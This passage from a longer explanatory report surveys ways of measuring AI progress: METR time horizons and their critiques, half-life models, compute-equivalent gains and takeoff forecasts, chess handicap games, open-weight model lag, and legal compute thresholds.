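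T = 2^(α/β)

This is a form of item response theory that uses the time humans take on a task to represent its difficulty. METR measures that time independently of the models' scores and assumes that difficulty increases with it, whereas Epoch's software has to infer difficulty from the scores.

GPT-5 makes a good worked example. METR's figures from August 2025, which tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. Those two points are enough to recover the curve. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes 2.45 doublings, and over that stretch the log-odds fall from 1.39 (a success rate of 80%) to 0. So β is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.565, and α is about 4.0. The rest follows from the formula:

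| Human time for the task | Log-odds | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.88 | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.67 | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1.02 | 26% |

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, while another model might run unattended all night and produce nothing useful.

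People also can't safely hand a model every job shorter than its horizon. At the horizon, half the attempts fail, and someone has to find out which ones. In a list of limitations that METR published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate. People may have to step in half as often, but the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

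The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could tell these groups apart in advance could confidently delegate the first, but the time horizon doesn't show which tasks belong to it.

The people METR times start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon often corresponds to less than eight hours of that employee's work. Repeating a task also doesn't make it longer. A thousand one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem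 that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The horizon expresses an AI system's performance in human time, but it doesn't give any person a score on that scale. METR removes failed human attempts before averaging, so the human times reflect only successful attempts. To compare a programmer with GPT-5, a researcher would have to give the programmer the whole task suite, count the failures and fit the same curve. A programmer who failed half of the two-hour tasks would also have a two-hour horizon.

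### The measurements up to November 2026

The values below come from more than one version of the suite, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
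| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | |

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take it literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those are guesses. A model that solves nearly every task also leaves few failures to fit the curve to, so the curve may cross 50% beyond most of the data. METR gets its intervals by drawing random samples of its tasks and repeating the calculation, and with so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones are in the sample. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

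Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update on November 20, 2026. Its title describes AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure." The new suite includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the work-week figure is less certain than the two-hour figure from 2025.

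Time horizons have been doubling faster. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months would multiply it by 10 in a year. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew by a factor of 600 from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which is a little over nine doublings in 42 months, or one every 4.6 months on average.

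The update also tested models on work that calls for judgment, and they did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them clearly useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose tasks like these because they resemble parts of AI research, such as deciding what to study next. Two tests are a small sample, but they come from the same organization and period as the work-week figure, and a single time horizon can't describe performance on both kinds of task.

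### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. If so, the logarithm of human time is an interval scale of difficulty, and a model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has improved as much as one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. To see how difficulty changes with task length, they replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for all the AIs, and required only that it never slope downward. The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat part, the time a human needs barely helps predict whether an AI will succeed, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

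To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They held out each group in turn, fitted the curves on the other four and predicted the results on the held-out group. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and their curves did better than METR's type of formula on all 12. Most of the gain came from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the correction mostly affects estimates for AIs from the GPT-4 era.

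The paper also estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. The logarithms of METR's horizons match these abilities almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than the paper's own corrected horizons do. METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, so its horizons seem to track ability quite well but give the wrong number of minutes in that range. METR's chart is still usable for the trend, but claims like "GPT-4 can do four-minute tasks" deserve less trust.

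The line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours either. Tasks of several weeks might be only slightly harder for AI than tasks of several days, or far harder. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a check that assumes a straight line could not detect a bend.

### How well does METR know the human times?

The time people take on a task varies a lot from person to person, and METR has only a few human attempts per task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer than the time spent on it raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every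 variation.

If METR's human completion times are all double their true values, every horizon is doubled too, but the doubling time is unchanged because the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length would matter more, because it would change the doubling time. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If METR overstated the times for its longest tasks by a factor of two relative to its shortest, the tasks would really span about 12 doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the estimate.

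The same error matters much more over a short period. An increase in the horizon from 2 hours to 16 hours is only three doublings. If the 16 hours should be 8, it is two doublings, and the doubling time for that period is 50% longer. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, had raised this worry about the apparent speed-up in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no human timings. ErnestScribbler describes a related bias that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, and progress would be faster than the chart shows.

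### Other kinds of work

A time horizon applies only to the kind of tasks used to measure it. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. If the gap is 100 times, a two-hour horizon in software corresponds to just over a minute of operating a computer by sight. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Horizons in other fields showed similar exponential growth, so fields differed much more in the length of their horizons than in their trends.

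For some kinds of work, the time horizon means little because human time predicts AI success poorly. METR found a weak relationship between the two for questions about videos. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), workers evaluated AI performance on thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs. Nguyen and Fithian cite the study as finding that human time predicted success poorly across this broad range of work. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, price did not predict success either.

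A weak relationship makes the curve nearly flat, so a small change in success rate moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 57% on tasks of a given length. With GPT-5's slope of 0.565, its horizon grows by a factor of 1.4. With a slope of 0.1, it grows by a factor of about 7. The title of the paper by Mertens and colleagues compares these two cases to waves and tides. When the curve is steep, AI progress sweeps over tasks of one length after another, like a wave. When it is flat, success rises gradually on short and long tasks together, like a tide, so a flat curve doesn't mean that AI is bad at the work. A plain success rate describes this kind of progress better than a horizon does.

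*The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, goes further and questions whether time is a sensible measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes no sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. A commenter replied that METR's claim is an observed regularity, which can be useful for prediction without a theory of difficulty. That is a fair answer for software tasks, where human time does predict success, but it doesn't help with inventing a new field of science, where nobody has data.

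The essay's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that METR needs tasks with a known solution that a computer can check, and those are the tasks developers can most easily train their models on. Kwa concedes this. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies build for training, which is difficult. METR has also found that its agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests, which code can pass even when a colleague would reject it.

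Horizons estimated from work inside AI companies are also much shorter than those on METR's scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two at 80% success, using estimates that OpenAI and Google made from their own staff's work. For the same models, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model's estimated horizon of 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, because the 26.7 hours was converted from capability index scores rather than measured by METR, and critics objected that real work includes requests nobody could fulfill. But the corrections would have to be very large to remove a 33-fold gap, and METR's own results on messy tasks also suggest that horizons on real work would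 be shorter.

In January 2026, before most of this evidence appeared, the critic Nathan Witkin attacked the way people used the chart. In his Transformer essay *Against the METR graph*, he wrote that it usually came with the message that AI is improving so fast that it may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten background knowledge and results that no program can grade.

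### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It is the rule pⁿ again, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute, an agent's chance of finishing halves with each additional T minutes, as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

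P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

The model's only parameter is T, the 50% horizon, so T determines the horizons for all other success rates. The 80% horizon is 0.32T, and the 99% horizon is T/69.

Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data fairly well. It fits GPT-5, which came out later, less well. Under the model, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR reported 25. For o3, the model implies 30 minutes and METR reported 20. Both gaps suggest that agents fail more often early in a task, and less often later, than they would at a constant failure rate. The comparison is only a rough test because, as Kwa points out, METR reads both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not separate measurements.

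Repeated runs are a better test of whether failures are due to chance. GPT-5 attempted each task near its horizon six times, and on roughly two-thirds of these tasks it always succeeded or always failed. If its failures were pure chance, each task would be a coin toss, and all six runs would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Across all 26 AIs, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent. Much of what looks like bad luck is therefore a difference between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

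Such differences between tasks also explain why the failure rate seems to fall. Suppose a model has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half. At a length of one hour, it succeeds on 12.5% of the first kind and 93% of the second, or 53% overall. At eight hours, it fails nearly all of the first kind but still completes 57% of the second, or 29% overall. A single constant failure rate that gave 53% success at one hour would give less than 1% at eight, so Ord's model could hold for each task without describing the average across tasks.

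### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

Ord's curve can be adjusted with an exponent k, giving P = 2^(−(t/T)^k). With k below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and k = 0.67 matches both of GPT-5's published horizons. All three curves below have the same 50% horizon, 137 minutes:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 26% |
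| Constant failure rate | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 9% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.67) | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 20% |

Two curves that agree at 50% and 80% can differ by a factor of two at 99%, so estimating the 99% horizon would require data at that level of reliability. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's whole suite had at the time. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect model would score 98% at every length, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. Even if that guess is right, it doesn't give the current length of the 99% horizon, which someone deciding whether to trust a model with payroll would need to know.

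### Hours, doublings and capability

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis objects to treating hours as amounts of capability. METR's formula summarizes a model's test results as α/β and raises 2 to that power to get the horizon, so the horizon is an exponential transformation of a test score. Measured in hours, the horizon rose by about 7 from Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours), which is more than it rose from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. But nobody believes that capability grew more in the ten weeks between those two releases than in the previous seven years.

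On an axis marked in doublings, the same step is about 1.3 doublings, while the step from a horizon of two seconds to one of five hours is about 13. METR normally plots its results this way, and some evidence supports this choice. Nguyen and Fithian found that, outside the flat stretch, difficulty rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of time. Their result still depends on the logistic curve, and it concerns difficulty on these software tasks. Lewis disputes the inference from such difficulty to general capability, as he does for every scale.

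Under the formula, with GPT-5's slope, doubling the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by 1.76, which is equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. A 50% success rate, for example, rises to 64%. "Twice the horizon" correctly describes the length of tasks, but the improvement, though real, is much less dramatic than "twice as capable" suggests.

Kwa's defense of the measure, written before Lewis's essay, rests on the trend over several years. Kwa had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds also hardly matters, because such errors barely change the slope when horizons range over several orders of magnitude. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports this. The argument is a good answer to complaints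 about noise, but it doesn't address Lewis's complaint. A steady slope shows that the logarithm of the horizon has grown steadily with time, but not whether each doubling adds the same amount of capability.

The slope has also turned out to be less constant than it looked. Kwa stood by the original extrapolation, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months and reaches one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If GPT-6 Astra was at about 40 hours in September 2026, a working month is about two doublings away. AI would get there by the spring of 2027 at the recent pace and by late 2027 at the original one. The exponential trend can't continue forever. If an AI system did at least as well as people on tasks of every length, its success rate might never drop to 50%, and its horizon would then be infinite. Kwa thinks this is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than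 exponential, but there is little data on when.

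## Compute-equivalents, handicaps and months behind

A chess engine that never loses to people has no measurable Elo lead over them, and an AI system that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. One can still measure a gap by counting how much of some resource would cancel it, such as the chess pieces an engine gives up at the start of a game, the extra computing operations used to train a weaker model, or the days a slower developer needs to reach a rival's old results.

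These measures rely on few assumptions about the underlying scores. Finding when a leader first reached a follower's present score only requires knowing which of two scores is higher, so rescaling the scores in any way that preserves their order leaves the number of months unchanged. Months and operations are also ratio scales, so it is meaningful to say that one lag is twice as long as another, although the model with the longer lag need not be twice as far behind in ability.

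### Training compute as a currency

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same performance. In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson described effective compute as a measure that combines compute with the quality of the algorithms. If a new training method needs a fifth of the operations an older one needed for the same performance, a run of 10²⁵ operations with the new method has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, measured relative to the older method.

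Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used a similar idea in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. They take a model trained with compute C, measure its score with the improvement, and estimate the training compute C′ it would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

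One of their examples concerns a grader, a model that rates many attempts at a math problem and picks the best. Training the grader on every step of the reasoning, instead of only on the final answer, raised the score by about 8 percentage points. With the older kind of grader, about 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, then

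compute-equivalent gain = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

It is a coincidence that the 8-point gain was worth about 8 times the compute. A 4-point gain would have been worth about 3 times the compute, and a 16-point gain about 70 times. Assuming that all points are equal makes little difference here, because 8 points is well inside the measured range. If the gain started from 52%, interpolating in log-odds would give about 7 times the compute.

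Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning, the extra training that many of these techniques require, typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. But a technique that requires little extra training can greatly increase the compute needed for each answer. Generating 100 solutions and letting a grader choose one allowed a small model to beat a model trained with 26 times as much compute, but took about 200 times the usual compute per answer. The researchers took all these figures from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate.

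### When the conversion breaks

The same improvement can have very different values on different tests. Google researchers fine-tuned a language model on scientific papers with the equations left intact. They also tried majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues converted the results:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
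|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700× | 1,200,000× |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67× | 2,400× |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5× | 6× |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 5× | 12× |

They call some of these figures implausibly high. The calculation involves dividing the technique's gain by the gain from extra compute, so the result can be huge when extra compute adds little. Suppose a technique adds 6 points on a test. If ten times the compute adds 20 points, the technique is worth doubling the compute. If ten times the compute adds only 2 points, the same technique is worth multiplying the compute by 1,000. A huge compute-equivalent gain may therefore mean that extra training barely helps on that test, rather than that the technique is remarkable.

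Some gaps in capability can't be expressed as an amount of training compute. A model without internet access can't report this morning's news, however long its developers train it. For the same reason, Davidson and colleagues give no figure for much of the software that turns a language model into an agent, since the bare model can't run code or operate laboratory equipment. Likewise, if GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories because of how it was built, no multiple of its training compute would measure its distance from a person on that ability.

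### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson's 2023 report uses effective compute to forecast how quickly AI will progress from systems that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to systems that can do 100%. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess is that training the more capable system takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the less capable one.

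The levels in between come from interpolation. In the simplest version, each tenfold increase in compute would add 20 percentage points, so AI would reach 40% of tasks at 10 times the starting compute, 60% at 100 times, 80% at 1,000 times and 100% at 10,000 times. Effective compute grows faster as investors spend more and as AI takes over more tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the resulting estimate: AI would go from 20% to 100% of tasks in about three years and become significantly superhuman within another year.

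The model thus ties a percentage to an amount of compute, which "57% of the way to AGI" does not. One can ask how much more compute the remaining tasks require and how fast the world is adding it. The answer depends on the factor of 10,000, which is a judgment and not a measurement. If the pace of progress depends only on the share of tasks already automated, the length of the transition is proportional to the number of tenfold steps. A true distance of 1,000,000 would lengthen the transition from three years to four and a half, and a distance of 100 would shorten it to one and a half. The forecast is therefore less sensitive to errors in the compute estimate than it looks.

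It is less robust to errors in the shape of the path. AI might still be able to do only 40% of tasks after three of the four steps, then gain the other 60% in the last one. The total distance would be the same, but automation would contribute less to progress early on, and most of the disruption would come at the end. The approach also assumes that AI could do every task with enough effective compute. If a tenth of cognitive work needs an ability that scaling does not provide, the 10,000 figure covers only the distance to 90%, and the rest depends on when someone invents that ability.

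### Fifty IQ points for ten times the compute?

An argument from 2026 uses the same resource scale to estimate how much more compute raises intelligence. AI scores on a typical benchmark go from 10% to 90% in about a year, during which effective compute grows about tenfold. On IQ tests, the chance that a person answers a given question correctly goes from 10% to 90% over a range of about 50 IQ points. If the two S-curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a stated uncertainty of 25 to 100. Intelligence would then grow with the logarithm of effective compute. Doubling it would add 15 points, and going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases.

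The IQ equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute depends on which benchmark is compared with the IQ question. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model has to gain about 21 points to go from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI, but about 55 points to do the same on WeirdML. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, those gains take 1.5 and 3.9 years. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, ten times the compute would equal about 33 IQ points based on ARC-AGI and 13 based on WeirdML. Because a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, its scores rise over a wider range of capability than they would on a single question. A proper comparison would therefore track single questions for both people and models, but nobody seems to have published one.

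Actual puzzle scores have also risen more slowly than 50 points a year. The best results on TrackingAI's offline test rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Defenders of the higher figure reply that AI takes longer to cross the human range because its abilities are uneven. They may be right, but then the 50-point figure describes a hypothetical AI with a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

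The human half of the argument is even weaker. Two people 50 IQ points apart do not have brains that differ tenfold in computing power, so the IQ gap must come from something like better algorithms or training, which nobody has measured in people. IQ is connected to compute only by the similar shape of the curves, and that is weak evidence because designers build benchmarks around current models, so scores would follow an S-curve at almost any speed of progress.

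Diminishing returns are a safer conclusion than the exchange rate. If each equal gain in test score requires multiplying compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute raises scores steadily rather than explosively. If compute grows tenfold a year, a gain of 25 to 100 points per tenfold increase puts an "IQ of 1,000" between 9 and 36 years away. That score would not be enough to predict what the extra ability could do, because the first system to reach a new level of difficulty may find many valuable problems still unsolved.

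### Playing without a rook

Games allow the same measurement to be made more cleanly, because players can hand over the resource and see the result. A handicap is fair when each side scores 50%. In Go, the weaker player places extra stones before the game begins, and amateur ranks are based on this custom, with one stone for each rank of difference. In January 2018, the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, and won. In chess, the stronger player starts without one of their pieces.

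Special versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have played more than a million handicap games online. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports rook-handicap games against club players and masters, and compares them with fast games against the world's top 50. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players of fast chess.

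| Leela gives up | Opponents | Pace | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn |

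A handicap makes games between engines and people informative again, because both sides can win. It also expresses the engine's lead in terms any chess player understands. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, starting without a rook makes its engine a fair match for a player rated about 2400, and starting without a knight makes it a fair match for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

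The results depend heavily on the time allowed. Without a rook, the engine performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones, a difference of almost 600 points. At both speeds, people started with an advantage that should win, but they needed time to avoid traps. No one in Jerusalem won with an extra rook while playing at less than 97% accuracy, as measured by another engine, and some lost at over 90%. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that anyone strong enough to win slow games at a given handicap also has a "fair time control", a pace at which the match is even. The gap can therefore be measured in time as well as in material.

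A few seconds can matter even with a very large handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for anyone who could outscore the engine in blitz after it gave up its queen in return for a knight. The engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so the organizers allowed one extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

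Elo ratings from ordinary games can't predict any of this, partly because handicap games reward a different skill. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that the engine must create and maintain tension, often by giving up even more material, and that playing the objectively best moves matters much less. The engine's developers tune it for this skill, and they expect its handicap results to improve faster than ordinary engine chess does. An engine may therefore be able to give a larger handicap because it has become better at beating weaker players, without becoming any stronger against equals.

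Piece handicaps are not an interval scale either. Beginners learn that a knight is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. At the start of a game, Leela Chess Zero values them closer to 3, 4 and 8, which would explain why Nakamura was surprised by how little he gained from getting a rook instead of a knight. The statement that an engine can give a rook is precise for certain opponents at a certain time control, but it can't be converted into how many times better the engine is.

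### Months behind

For AI models, the most common handicap is time. People often ask how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as the open model on an index of many benchmarks. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

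By December 3 the lag was 93 days, although Kimi hadn't changed. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an estimate made on a model's release date shows its lag at its smallest. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Both figures leave out closed models that companies had built but not released.

The lag also depends on the subject and the test:

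| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capabilities index, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities index, average | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models' lag in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Public tests can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or on similar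 material, so someone who needs a model for unfamiliar work should probably give the private figure more weight.

Trends in the lag depend just as much on the test. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the shrinking lag on one index in a straight line and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin also points out that the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's count was 93 days.

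Even if a lag stays constant in months, the gap in capability can grow, because its size depends on how fast the leader improves. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month lag amounted to 2 points when the record was rising by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, it amounts to almost 5.

These are averages, and real releases come in jumps. Suppose one closed model scores 150 on January 1 and the next scores 158 on May 1. An open model that scores 150 on April 30 matches the best closed score four months late. The next day its lag is still four months, but it is 8 points behind. Such jumps can help explain why Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points alongside its four-month lag, when four months of steady progress would give a gap of only 5.

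A lag in months can be converted into a ratio of time horizons. If the leader's horizon doubles every D months, it is 2^(L/D) times as long as that of a follower L months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months, which makes the closed models' horizon 1.74 times as long. At that ratio, open models can handle tasks of about 7 hours when closed models can handle 12-hour tasks, and about 28 hours when closed models reach 48. The difference grows from 5 hours to 20 even though the ratio stays the same. If the closed models' horizon doubled every 3.6 months instead, the same lag would mean a ratio of 2.3.

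A lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, so it also can't show how long catching up will take. A follower can often make the same progress faster than the leader did by copying published methods or training on the leader's outputs, but it may take longer if it can't get enough chips.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk," and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is practical for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and poor test results don't lower it.

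A fixed number of raw operations buys more capability every year, however. Epoch AI lists estimated training compute beside its index as it stood in May 2026:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Index | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 | Yes |
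| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points above GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute, yet only GPT-4 exceeds the European compute threshold. Grok 4 may have used more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi for about the same score. A threshold based on effective compute would follow capability more closely, but regulators would have to agree on how efficient each developer's methods are, and developers keep those methods secret.

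Improvements after training can let more capable models stay below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and spends another 1% on fine-tuning. The total is still below the threshold. But if the fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on some dangerous skill, the model performs on that skill like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Davidson and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test models with the best available enhancements and leave a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model reaches a concerning level of capability. The AI Act partly addresses the problem by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach warrant it.

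## Paid work, shares of work and speed-ups

Employers usually judge a new tool by the hours and money it saves. Both are measured on ratio scales, so "half the cost" and "twice as fast" have a definite meaning when they describe the same work. But reports about AI in the workplace often mix up four quantities, and one can be high while another is low.

Suppose drafting takes 40% of the hours in an office and data entry another 20%. Graders who don't know who wrote what find the AI's drafts at least as good as the staff's in 80% of cases. The AI could do all the drafting and data entry, but so far the staff give it only a quarter of the drafting, or 10% of the office's hours. Checking and correcting those drafts takes a fifth as long as writing them did. The office therefore saves 8% of its hours and finishes its work 1/0.92, or about 1.09, times as fast.

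| Quantity | In this office | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 80% | Graders compare the AI's output with a professional's |
| Share of work AI could do | 60% | Raters go through descriptions of job tasks |
| Share of work AI does | 10% | Usage records, or counts of who wrote what |
| Speed-up factor | 1.09 | Time for the same work with AI and without |

A headline could truthfully give any of the four.

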